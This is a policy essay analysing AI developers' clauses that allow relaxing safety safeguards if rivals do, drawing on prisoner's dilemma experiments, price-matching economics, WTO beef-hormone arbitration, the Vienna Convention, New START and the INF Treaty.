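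In *A Continuous Dilemma*, Friedman and Oprea (2012) tested how much cooperation depends on how quickly players can respond to each other. Pairs of students played a prisoner's dilemma for 60 seconds, then changed partners. When they could switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment, the median rate of mutual cooperation was about 90% in most versions of the game. When they could switch only eight times a minute, mutual cooperation settled at roughly 30%, and when they chose just once, it almost disappeared.

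Further sessions varied the number of decision points from 2 to 60. Cooperation rose almost linearly as the gaps between decision points shrank. Defecting benefits a player only until the other player reacts, so a player who expects a reaction within a second has little to gain.

Developers' situation is much closer to the slow versions. A company with quarterly reviews has eight decision points in two years, and it has to work out what its rival did, whereas the students could see their partner's choice on the screen. The students also had only two options and small stakes, so I wouldn't read the 30% as a forecast.

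Friedman and Oprea also mention an older experiment by Rapoport, Guyer and Gordon whose payoffs, once rescaled, match our example with *c* = 3 and *v* = 2. Over 300 rounds, players cooperated about 55% of the time. By our formula, copying the other player should have been enough to make defection unprofitable for them, so satisfying the condition is far from a guarantee that people will cooperate.

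### The problem with a very large threat

Under wholesale relaxation, a rival that cuts its safeguards by one point may see us cut ours by 80. This gives the rival a powerful reason not to make the first cut, but the rule causes problems once that cut has been made.

The economist George Stigler described the same problem in criminal law. In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, Stigler (1974) points out that if the penalty for stealing five dollars is the loss of a hand, the thief "had just as well take $5,000". Such a penalty lacks what he called marginal deterrence, a reason to prefer the smaller offence to the larger. Freakonomics traces the idea to Cesare Beccaria in the eighteenth century and to Thomas More's *Utopia* of 1516, where More objects to punishing theft and murder alike because the thief then has a reason to kill.

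In the next table, we and the rival both start with safeguards at 80, and the rival has no clause of its own. One period after the rival cuts, we drop as far as our rule allows. The figures are the rival's total gain or loss if it gains 10 for each point it cuts and loses 18 for each point we cut.

| Rival's cut | Wholesale relaxation | Proportional matching | Stay-above rule, margin 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
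| 1 | −1,430 | −8 | +10 |
| 5 | −1,390 | −40 | +50 |
| 10 | −1,340 | −80 | +10 |
| 20 | −1,240 | −160 | −70 |
| 40 | −1,040 | −320 | −230 |
| 80 | −640 | −640 | −550 |

In the wholesale column, the rival's payoff rises as it cuts more. A rival that has slipped to 75, perhaps by accident or because a new manager misjudged us, gains another 750 by cutting to 0. Under proportional matching, it would lose 8 for each further point it cut, so it has a reason to stop at 75 and to restore its safeguards.

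A strict trigger changes where the problem occurs. Suppose our clause allows wholesale relaxation only once the rival falls to 50 or below. The rival can then drop to 51 and gain 290 without any response. If something pushes it to 50 or below, it again has no reason to stop. Anthropic's old footnote, which applied only when a rival posed a serious risk for the world, worked roughly this way.

There is a reasonable case for large threats when detection is poor. As a first approximation, Stigler takes the expected punishment to be the punishment times the chance of receiving it, so a $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction deters as much as a certain fine of $100. Likewise, if we notice only one cut in ten, we have to relax our safeguards by 5.6 points for each point we see a rival cut, which only wholesale relaxation allows. But the hardest safeguards to observe are those against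 theft and harmful action by the model, and a rival's carelessness is a bad reason to drop our own.

Large threats also do more damage when we accuse the wrong company. Stigler notes that convicting innocent people encourages crime, because it narrows the gap between the punishment the guilty and the innocent can expect. Suppose we respond to 90% of real cuts, but also relax our safeguards 30% of the time when the rival has done nothing. Cutting then raises the chance of a response by only 60 percentage points, and the response needed to deter a cut rises from 0.56 to 0.93 per unit of the rival's cut. If false alarms occur 40% of the time, even full matching doesn't deter the rival.

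### The free cut inside the margin

Under the stay-above rule, the rival's best move is to cut by exactly 5 points, the size of the margin. We are already 5 points more protective than a rival at 75, so we are not allowed to respond, and the rival keeps a gain of 50. The rival gains from any cut smaller than 11.25 points.

Each point taken off the margin reduces this gain by 10. But if the margin is smaller than developers' typical error in judging each other's safeguards, two careful companies that underrate each other will both gradually lower their safeguards. If that error is 5, the margin must be at least 5, which lets the rival cut 5 points without being matched. The choice of margin therefore has to balance preventing this decline against limiting the rival's gain.

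We can avoid much of this by dropping the fixed margin and cutting less than a point for each point the rival cuts. Suppose our normal level is 80 and we may close 70% of the distance between it and the rival's level. With the rival at 78 we could go to 78.6, with the rival at 40 to 52, and with the rival at 0 to 24. We would always remain above the rival, and the rival would lose 2.6 on each point it cut, starting with the first.

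This rule also handles mistakes better. If two developers at 80 both follow it and underrate each other by 5, they drift down only to about 68, because each answers a perceived cut with a smaller one. But matching 70% of a cut leaves less room for error about the rival's motives, because it deters only if the safeguard costs no more than 3.26, against 3.8 for full matching. No developer's framework contains a clause like this rule.

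### Experiments and models of partial cooperation

In most research on the prisoner's dilemma, players can only cooperate or defect. In the continuous version, they can cooperate to any degree, which is more like a developer choosing a safeguard level.

Wahl and Nowak (1999), in *The Continuous Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied which strategies survive in that game when players make errors. The cooperative strategies that could resist invasion by defectors made high opening offers, always offered more than the partner had in the previous round, and offered full cooperation only to a partner who did the same. A stay-above rule lacks the third property, since it keeps us at 80 when the rival is at 76. The 70% rule has all three if we start at 80.

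Their necessary condition for cooperation to emerge is *b*(1 − *p*) > *c*, where *b* is the benefit to the partner, *c* the cost to the giver and *p* the rate of errors. A unit of safeguards in our example costs its developer a net 1 and gives the other developer 2, so cooperation can emerge only if errors occur less than half the time. That limit is generous, but meeting it does not guarantee cooperation.

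*Evolutionary dynamics of the continuous iterated prisoner's dilemma* is a later analysis of a limited set of strategies. In it, a generous strategy earns the most possible against its own kind, but uncooperative strategies can always invade its equilibrium. A developer that keeps its safeguards above a rival's might likewise do well among similar developers and still lose ground to a company that exploits the difference.

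Gilbert Roberts and Thomas Sherratt proposed a more cautious strategy in 1998, called raising the stakes. The player invests a little at first and more whenever the partner matches it. Timothy Killingback and Michael Doebeli objected that this strategy could evolve into defection. In 2002 they offered an alternative in which a player's investment depends on how well the player did in the last round, and showed that cooperation could grow from very low levels.

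People seem to build cooperation in steps. In *The development of cooperative relationships*, participants chose how much money to give a partner, and the experimenters doubled each gift, which gave the same ratio of benefit to cost as in our example. Donations rose over successive rounds, whether the partner was free to choose or was a stooge who returned the same amount. Participants also closely matched changes in what their partner gave.

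This gives some hope that two developers stuck at 40 could climb back in small steps even if no rule forced them to.

The most recent evidence is less encouraging. In *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025) had people play in groups of two, three, four, six and nine. Each game ended at a random moment, after about a minute on average. One of their three sets of payoffs has the same proportions as our example. They kept the payoffs for full cooperation, full defection and a lone dissenter equal across group sizes, so that in theory cooperation was no harder to sustain in larger groups.

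Cooperation fell anyway as groups got larger. Martínez-Martínez and Normann attribute this to uncertainty about what the others will do. When they let participants choose any level between full cooperation and none, cooperation fell sharply, and they suggest that intermediate levels caused conflict to escalate instead of letting cooperation build gradually.

This is a problem for proportional matching, which relies on small responses to small cuts, because a small cut may look harmless to the player who makes it and hostile to the one who receives it. But a rival could still choose intermediate levels of safeguards under a wholesale relaxation clause. The experiment is a better argument for a fixed minimum that everyone can recognise, with matching only above it, than for wholesale relaxation.

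In theory, a developer can influence a rival without finely graded responses. *Autocratic strategies for iterated games with arbitrary action spaces* proves that a player can enforce a fixed linear relationship between its own payoff and its opponent's while using a restricted set of actions, sometimes only two, even against an opponent with infinitely many options. But a developer that switches between two levels of safeguards could respond proportionately on average and still spend periods at the lower one, and an attacker may need only one such period.

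### A penalty that leaves the total unchanged

Matching has another weakness, which the deterrence formula leaves out. After the rival cuts, we are both worse off if we carry out our threat than if the rival returns to 80 and we don't retaliate. The rival can cut for one period, keep the gain, and then propose that arrangement. If it expects us to agree, our threat doesn't deter it.

Heitzig, Lessmann and Zou (2011), in *Self-enforcing strategies to deter free-riding in the climate change mitigation game*, make this objection to copying strategies generally. Their alternative, Linear Compensation, is for countries that have agreed how much each will reduce its emissions. A country that falls short owes more next time, and the others owe less:

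new obligation = target + (own shortfall − average shortfall) × factor

Suppose three countries each owe 10 units and one delivers only 4. Its shortfall is 6, and the average shortfall is 2. With a factor of 1.5, it owes 16 in the next period and the others owe 7 each, so the total stays at 30. If all three then deliver what they owe, each obligation returns to 10.

Because the total never falls, no other arrangement would suit every country better, and the offender can't talk the others out of the penalty. Heitzig and colleagues prove that no country or group of countries can gain by departing from the rule if the factor is large enough. When all countries benefit equally, any factor above 1/*d* is enough, or about 1.11 when the discount factor *d* is 0.9. Random errors don't accumulate, because each obligation starts from the fixed target rather than from past behavior. Heitzig and colleagues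 consider the harsh punishments in earlier models less stable and less practical.

If a rival slips from 80 to 70 for one period, a factor of 1.2 would require it to go to 86 and let us go to 74. The analogy with carbon emissions fails here. A tonne of carbon does the same damage whoever emits it, so one country's extra effort makes up for another's shortfall. But attackers who look for the weakest model would use ours at 74, and the rival's 86 wouldn't stop them.

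The proof also assumes that everyone's contribution is public after each period, that a market equalises the cost of contributing, and that contributions have no upper limit. None of these assumptions holds for safeguards. The idea of repayment is still useful, since a developer that lapsed could owe extra protection for a time while the others kept their safeguards unchanged. But it would have to accept that obligation voluntarily, and a developer that has just cut its safeguards may well be unwilling to.

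### Shops that promise to match prices

The nearest commercial parallel is a shop's promise to match any competitor's price. The economist Steven Salop argued in 1986 that such promises can keep prices high, even though they sound fiercely competitive.

Suppose two shops each sell 100 radios a week at £10, and a radio costs them £6, so each earns £400. If one cuts its price to £9 and takes all the customers, it earns £600. If the other has promised to match the cut, the customers stay where they are and the first shop earns £300, which is £100 less than before, so neither shop undercuts.

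Laboratory experiments mostly support this. In experiments reported in 2007 by Enrique Fatás and Juan Mañez, and separately by Subhasish Dugar, sellers who could promise to match rivals' prices moved towards the high price that a cartel would choose. Outside the laboratory, Ran Zhuo (2017) found that Amazon's prices rose by about six percentage points after large American chains promised to match them.

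A fast response can have a similar effect without any promise. In the early 1990s, for example, a shared computer system let airlines watch one another's fares and rapidly adjust their own. Friedman and Oprea cite the US Department of Justice's view that this helped the airlines keep fares high and cost consumers up to $2 billion.

A promise to match rivals' prices doesn't necessarily make prices higher than they would otherwise be. Morten Hviid and Greg Shaffer showed in 1999 that the effect on prices can vanish in theory if customers find claiming the lower price even slightly troublesome, because a shop that undercuts will then win some of them. Sridhar Moorthy and Ralph Winter argued in 2006 that a cheap shop may make the promise to show poorly informed customers that it is cheap, and their data on Canadian retailers fitted that explanation.

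Regulators dislike price matching in shops because it can keep prices high, but a similar mechanism might be welcome in AI, since strong safeguards are good for nearly everyone. The comparison holds only if a developer cuts safeguards mainly to win customers from its rivals, and those rivals match the cut quickly enough to keep them. A filter that annoys legitimate users might fit. If every developer loosened its filter within a week of the first, nobody would gain customers by going first.

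But a developer that cuts its monitoring and wins no customers still saves computing power, whereas a shop that cuts its price and wins no customers loses money on every sale. Matching therefore removes the rival's competitive advantage but not its savings. In the example, if 1.5 of the 3 units saved come from customers who would return once we matched, the required response falls from 0.56 to 0.32. If none do, it stays at 0.56, and the threat depends entirely on how much the rival values our safeguards.

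Customers also alert shops to a competitor's lower prices by bringing in its advertisement. A business that wants fewer refusals might likewise tell its AI supplier that another company's filter is more permissive, but no customer will report that a rival has stopped monitoring its own agents.

### Rivals who don't mind

All of this assumes that a rival loses something when we cut. A developer that thinks the dangers are exaggerated has a small *v*. At *v* = 0.5 we would have to answer each unit it cuts with a cut of about 5.6 units, and at *v* = 0 no cut would be large enough to deter it. Some rivals might welcome our cut, because customers, journalists and regulators could no longer point to our safeguards as an example for them to follow. The clause would encourage such a company to cut more than it would deter it, and wholesale relaxation would encourage it more than proportional matching.

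The threat of a cut also deters a rival only if the rival believes it. OpenAI's clause permits a cut but doesn't promise one. The more a developer cares about safety, the less a rival has to fear from its clause, because the cut would harm the public as well as the rival. In the example, a developer that values each unit at 4 and pays 3 for it loses 1 per period by carrying out the threat.

A developer's past conduct also affects whether rivals believe its threats. Mowshowitz reports that Oliver Habryka had set up a prediction market on whether Anthropic's commitments would ever force it to pause, and that it stood at about 0% in April 2026. A rival that saw Anthropic rewrite an explicit promise to stop has little reason to believe an optional threat, though this may be less true of a threat that saves money when carried out.

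OpenAI's condition about overall risk weakens the threat further. A cut that satisfies the condition does the rival almost no harm, so the rival has little to fear. The clause can therefore excuse a cut by OpenAI, but it can hardly deter one by the rival. Removing the condition would make the threat stronger and the clause much more dangerous, and I don't think that would be worth it.

A developer could instead threaten to withhold something that the rival wants but whose loss would do the public little harm. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists things that AI companies could share, including reports of safety incidents, methods for making models behave as intended, and computing power for safety work. A group that offered some of these only to members with adequate safeguards would give each member a reason to keep its safeguards. The group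 could also withdraw these benefits in steps as a member's safeguards weakened, so that each further cut would bring a further loss. Withholding safety methods from a careless developer may make it more dangerous, so it would be better to withhold computing power and commercial benefits.

Felstead's main concern is that such cooperation could attract antitrust scrutiny, and that this possibility alone may deter companies. Antitrust laws are meant to prevent competitors from agreeing to restrict output or exchange sensitive information. In 2024, Anthropic asked American regulators for guidance on what safety coordination they permit. A company can publish a matching clause without making an agreement with anyone, which may be part of the clause's appeal.

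OpenAI's charter, which Felstead quotes, commits the company to stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" and start assisting it if that project comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. A rival that believed this would have a reason to be careful, at least if it was near the front and wanted the help. But the charter leaves OpenAI to decide which projects qualify, so this reward is hardly more certain than the threat.

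## What do trade law and arms control show about proportionate responses?

Proportionate responses in trade and arms control have limited the damage from broken promises, but they have a poor record of making the offender comply. The European Union kept its ban on American beef despite more than a decade of carefully measured retaliatory tariffs, and Russia did not return to nuclear inspections after the United States withheld its own data. Leaving a treaty was no better at securing compliance. AI developers could copy some of the rules that keep these responses in proportion, but states designed those rules for disputes in which retaliation mainly harms the parties themselves.

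### How the WTO limits retaliation

The World Trade Organization (WTO), which administers the main trade agreements between states, lets a member retaliate if another breaks the rules and doesn't fix the violation by a deadline. Retaliation usually means raising tariffs on the offender's goods. Under the WTO's dispute rules, reproduced in the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, retaliation is the "last resort" and needs authorization first.

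The retaliation must be "equivalent to the level of the nullification or impairment", meaning the harm the injured member has suffered. If the offender thinks the proposed amount is too high, arbitrators set the figure and neither side can appeal. The injured member can't retaliate while the arbitrators work, and it must stop once the offender removes the measure or the two sides settle. Under the AI clauses, the developer that gains from the response also decides its size.

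### Beef hormones, step by step

In 1989, the European Communities (EC), the EU's forerunner, banned meat from cattle treated with growth hormones, which most American cattle receive. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, recounts the dispute in *The U.S.-EU Beef Hormone Dispute* (2017). A WTO panel ruled against the ban in 1997 because the EC had not assessed the risk. The EC missed its deadline to comply, 13 May 1999, and the United States asked to retaliate against $202 million of trade a year. The EC replied that the ban cost American exporters at most $53.3 million.

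In the WTO's *European Communities* (1999), the arbitrators estimated what the United States would export each year if the EC had lifted the ban on the deadline, then subtracted what it could still export with the ban in place. They did this separately for high-quality beef and offal.

The EC admitted 11,500 tonnes of high-quality beef a year from the United States and Canada together at a reduced tariff. The arbitrators assumed that the two countries would fill this quota, gave the United States 92% of it based on its share of other markets, and accepted the American price of $5,342 a tonne. That came to $56.5 million. They subtracted $23.9 million for hormone-free beef that would still get in, leaving $32.7 million.

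For offal, they started from average American exports of 65,568 tonnes a year before the ban. They cut this by 18.4% because Europeans were eating less offal, multiplied it by $1,689 a tonne, and subtracted $1.8 million for continuing exports. They took off another 5% for offal that went into pet food, which the ban didn't cover. The result was $84.1 million, and the total award was $116.8 million a year.

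The arbitrators had poor evidence on how much of the offal went into pet food. The EC claimed 31.7%, while the United States accepted 5%. Neither side had documents, so the arbitrators used the 5% that the United States conceded. If they had used the EC's figure, the award would have been about $93 million, a fifth lower.

The United States also wanted $20.1 million for sales that its marketing would have won if the ban had never existed. The arbitrators refused because they were asking what would happen if the ban ended in 1999, and they thought the link between those sales and the ban was too speculative. They also held that retaliation is meant to induce compliance, but that this purpose doesn't justify a punitive amount.

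Injured members have often asked for far more than arbitrators allowed. The table adds three cases to the American hormones claim: an earlier dispute over bananas, Canada's hormones claim, and an EU claim over American duties on Spanish olives. The figures for Canada come from the WTO's parallel decision and the European Commission's *WT/DS48*. The figures for olives come from Third World Network, a research and advocacy group.

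| Case | Amount claimed per year | Amount allowed | Claim divided by award |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States against EC, bananas (1999) | $520 million | $191.4 million | 2.7 |
| United States against EC, hormones (1999) | $202 million | $116.8 million | 1.7 |
| Canada against EC, hormones (1999) | C$75 million | C$11.3 million | 6.6 |
| EU against United States, olives (2025) | About $30 million | $13.64 million | 2.2 |

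Claimants may ask for too much because they expect the arbitrators to cut the figure, so these ratios don't measure honest error. The EC was no more reliable when it was the one accused, since it put the American loss at less than half of what the arbitrators found.

An AI developer has no arbitrator to correct its claim. Suppose a developer at 80 faces a rival at 60 and overstates the 20-point gap by 1.7 times, the smallest ratio in the table. It would claim a gap of 34 and drop to 46, saying it was matching the rival. Even with a margin of 5, it could drop to 51, which is 9 points less protective than the rival.

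Measuring in money doesn't make equivalence exact, either. *The ‘Equivalent’ Standard in WTO Arbitrations of Trade Remedy Disputes* describes the difficulty of choosing a reasonable estimate of what trade would have been without the breach when the offending measure is a duty on goods that a government considers unfairly cheap. Spamann, in *The Myth of ‘Rebalancing’ Retaliation in WTO Dispute Settlement Practice*, goes further and questions whether any sensible basis for comparison exists. In the hormones case, the arbitrators compared the value of unsold American beef with the value of European goods facing a prohibitive tariff. But equal losses of trade can cause unequal harm, because a rancher who loses a $1,000 sale can sell the beef to somebody else, while a cheesemaker may find it harder to replace an American customer.

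### What became of the ban

In July 1999 the United States put 100% duties on European products including Roquefort cheese, truffles and Dijon mustard. It spared British goods because Britain supported lifting the EU's ban on hormone-treated beef. The EU kept the ban, and in 2003 made it permanent for one hormone and provisional for five others.

The two sides then disagreed over whether the amended ban complied. According to the US trade representative's office, the WTO's Appellate Body concluded in 2008 that the United States had not broken the rules by continuing to retaliate, and left open whether the amended ban was legal. In 2009 the two sides agreed that the EU would admit more hormone-free beef without duty while the United States scaled back its tariffs. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-EU Beef Hormone Dispute* (2012), an earlier edition of the same report, dates the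 end of the tariffs to May 2011.

American producers later complained that Australia, Uruguay and Argentina were filling the settlement's new quota, and in December 2016 the United States took steps to bring the tariffs back. It abandoned that effort in 2019, when the EU reserved 35,000 of the quota's 45,000 tonnes for American beef, phased in over seven years, according to EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service. Under the agreement's text on govinfo, the United States may not suspend its tariff concessions over the ban while the agreement is in force.

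The ban survived. Food Safety News' *EU protects food standards in agreement with U.S* (2025) reports that the European Commission called its food-safety rules a "clear red line" in trade talks. The United States received compensation, which has some value, but the EU never complied.

Equivalence helps to explain this because it caps the penalty at what the victim loses, while the offender weighs the penalty against what it gains from the measure. The ban was popular with European consumers and farmers, so tariffs on $116.8 million of trade were evidently tolerable. A larger penalty might have worked, but there is little evidence for that. Earlier American duties on about $93 million of European goods, from 1989 to 1996, had also failed to end the ban.

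The limit did stop a bitter dispute from growing. For nearly 12 years, retaliation stayed within a sum that neither government had chosen. In 2009 the United States planned to change the list of targeted products and triple the duty on Roquefort to 300%, which the EU called an escalation, but then postponed the change and settled.

The case is an awkward parallel for AI in one respect, because the offender was the side with the stricter safety rule and the tariffs put pressure on Europe to relax it. An AI developer that keeps its safeguards while rivals undercut it faces similar pressure. The EU's experience suggests that a party can bear moderate losses for a long time if it values the rule enough.

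### What the law of treaties allows

General international law is less precise than the WTO's rules. Its main provision on broken treaties is Article 60 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969* (Trans-Lex, 1969). If one party to a two-state treaty commits a material breach, the other may end the treaty or suspend it "in whole or in part". A breach is material if a state repudiates the treaty without legal grounds or violates a provision essential to its purpose. A state may therefore respond to a material breach by abandoning the whole treaty, but a minor breach doesn't release it from the treaty.

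If the treaty has many parties, a state that the breach specially affects may suspend the treaty only in its dealings with the offender. Any other party may suspend its own obligations generally only if the breach radically changes every party's position. This rule suits disarmament treaties, where one state's secret weapons threaten everybody. Developers who cite a careless rival similarly claim that one unprotected model changes the situation for all of them. But the claim fails if the rival's safeguards are only slightly weaker.

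Article 60 also has an exception that is directly relevant to AI safeguards. A state may not suspend provisions that protect people under humanitarian treaties because of another party's breach. If one army mistreats its prisoners of war, the other must still treat the prisoners it holds decently, because the protection is for the prisoners.

A separate body of law covers countermeasures, in which a state breaks one of its own obligations to press another state to stop breaking the law. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, codified the rules in 2001. The rules are not a treaty, but courts often rely on them.

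Article 49 allows countermeasures only to induce the offender to comply, and requires the injured state to choose, as far as possible, measures that let it resume the obligation later. Article 51 requires countermeasures to be "commensurate with the injury suffered", taking into account the seriousness of the breach and the rights at stake. Article 50 prohibits countermeasures that affect fundamental human rights or the humanitarian ban on reprisals. The injured state must also call on the offender to comply, offer to negotiate, and stop its countermeasures once the offender complies.

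Arbitrators have assessed whether a response was proportionate without a common unit for measuring the two sides' actions. In 1978, France refused to let Pan Am passengers leave their plane in Paris because the airline had switched to a smaller aircraft in London. The United States moved to bar certain Air France flights to Los Angeles. The arbitrators accepted that they could compare the two actions only approximately, considered the principle at stake as well as the lost revenue, and found that the American response was not clearly disproportionate.

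The International Court of Justice was stricter in 1997. Hungary had abandoned its share of a joint dam project on the Danube, and Czechoslovakia responded by diverting most of the river into a canal on its own territory. The court held that Hungary had no right to withdraw, but that Czechoslovakia's response was disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of the river. The judges reached this conclusion without needing a number. A neutral panel could probably also recognise that cutting safeguards from 80 to 0 is excessive when the rival is at 78, but it would struggle to choose between 45 and 50.

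### New START

New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia that took effect in 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each side could inspect the other's bases, and the two countries exchanged data twice a year and notified each other when they moved missiles.

On 21 February 2023, President Putin announced that Russia was suspending the New START treaty. Russia stopped inspections and data exchanges but said it would stay within the numerical limits. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and responded in stages. In March it withheld its detailed twice-yearly data. From 1 June it also withheld notifications about the status and location of its missiles and launchers, stopped sharing flight-test data, and revoked the visas of Russian inspectors.

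The State Department described these steps as proportionate and reversible, and said the United States would keep to the central limits. The United States also published its overall totals in May 2023, so it remained slightly more open than Russia. Both countries continued to warn each other of ballistic missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement.

When Russia dropped verification under New START but kept the treaty's limits, the United States did much the same, which was close to proportional matching, category by category. The response did not induce Russia to resume inspections. The limits seem to have mostly held, although the State Department, which couldn't be sure without inspections, reported in January 2025 that Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024.

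In September 2025, Putin offered to observe New START's limits for a year after the treaty ended if the United States did too. President Trump let the treaty expire on 5 February 2026 and called for a new one. Russia's foreign minister said shortly afterwards that his country would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. The expiry left the two largest nuclear arsenals without binding limits for the first time in decades, but neither country had dropped the limits in retaliation.

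### The INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two sides had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied.

For more than four years, the United States limited its response to protests, export restrictions on two Russian companies, and treaty-permitted research on a missile of its own. None of this changed Russia's position. In December 2018 the United States gave Russia 60 days to comply. On 2 February 2019 it suspended its own obligations and gave six months' notice of withdrawal, and Russia suspended the treaty in turn. The treaty ended on 2 August.

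Sixteen days later, the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile that the treaty would have banned. Russia proposed a moratorium on deployments, which NATO countries dismissed because they believed Russia had already deployed such missiles. In 2024 the United States sent a launcher for intermediate-range missiles to the Philippines, and Russia fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile at Dnipro, Ukraine. In August 2025 Russia announced it no longer considered itself bound by its moratorium.

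The New START and INF cases differ in more than the American response, so comparing them can't establish that matching preserved the limits or that wholesale exit destroyed them. Russia breached New START's verification rules, but it breached the INF Treaty's ban itself. INF inspections had ended long before 2019, so the United States had little to withhold except its own compliance with the ban. China, which wasn't a party, had also built a large force of the missiles the treaty banned, and American officials cited this as a reason to leave.

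China's role suggests a reason to distrust wholesale responses to a rival's breach. A party that already wants to be rid of an obligation can use the breach to drop all of it. A developer that finds its safeguards expensive might likewise cite a careless rival to justify cuts it already wanted to make. It would gain less from this excuse under proportional matching.

### Which lessons carry over to AI

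Relaxing safeguards is not a countermeasure in the legal sense. In all of these disputes, the offender had broken a written promise to the party that responded. A rival that releases a poorly protected model has usually promised OpenAI or Anthropic nothing, so neither company can claim to be enforcing an agreement. A competitor-conditional clause is closer to the withdrawal clause in the INF Treaty, which let either side leave if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests.

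The INF Treaty required a withdrawing state to give six months' notice and name the events that justified its decision. OpenAI promises only to acknowledge publicly that it has adjusted its safeguards. A developer could adopt both treaty requirements on its own. It would then have to name the rival and describe the evidence while there was still time for someone to correct a mistake.

These precedents are hardest to apply to AI developers because the harm falls on different people. American tariffs hurt European exporters and American shoppers who had done nothing wrong, but both groups belonged to the countries in the dispute. The measures under New START mostly denied information to Russia. A developer that weakens its biology filter puts people everywhere at greater risk, most of them unconnected to either company, while its rival may hardly notice.

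The exception for humanitarian treaties therefore fits safeguards better than WTO equivalence does. The exception doesn't legally bind companies, and safeguards are less absolute than the ban on mistreating prisoners, since a filter may protect nobody if it blocks help that is freely available elsewhere. But a rival's misconduct is no reason to remove a safeguard that still protects people. This supports keeping security and the monitoring of a developer's own models outside any matching clause.

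The American measures of 2023 also suggest that a developer should not withhold information from a careless rival. When the United States withheld information, each side became less certain about what the other was doing. Among AI developers, that uncertainty would worsen the tendency to underrate each other's safeguards, which can lead two careful companies to relax their own.

Some procedural lessons apply even without a treaty. One is to name the obligations that will stay in force whatever happens, as the United States did with the central limits. For a developer, this would be a fixed minimum level of safeguards. Another is to keep responses reversible, which is a further reason to leave a relaxed filter running without letting it block anything.

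Developers could also copy the arbitrators' treatment of evidence. If a developer can't document how far a rival falls short, it should use the figure the rival concedes. The rival might exaggerate its safeguards, but the developer could no longer pick a number that suits it.

AI developers could agree on how to compare safeguards before they need to. The arbitrator in the olives case set the amount for the current breach and, according to Bahamas Trade Info's *WTO circulates arbitration decision in US-EU ripe olives dispute* (2025), also set a method that the EU may use if the United States applies the same measure to other European farm products. Developers have no common unit like the dollar, but they could choose which safeguards count, which tests to use and who runs them while none of them knows who will be careless.

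Someone also has to enforce the result, which even the WTO struggles to do. Third World Network doubts that the Trump administration will follow WTO rules. A group of AI companies would have less power over its members than the WTO does, unless a government required them to accept a neutral tester's finding before cutting any safeguards.
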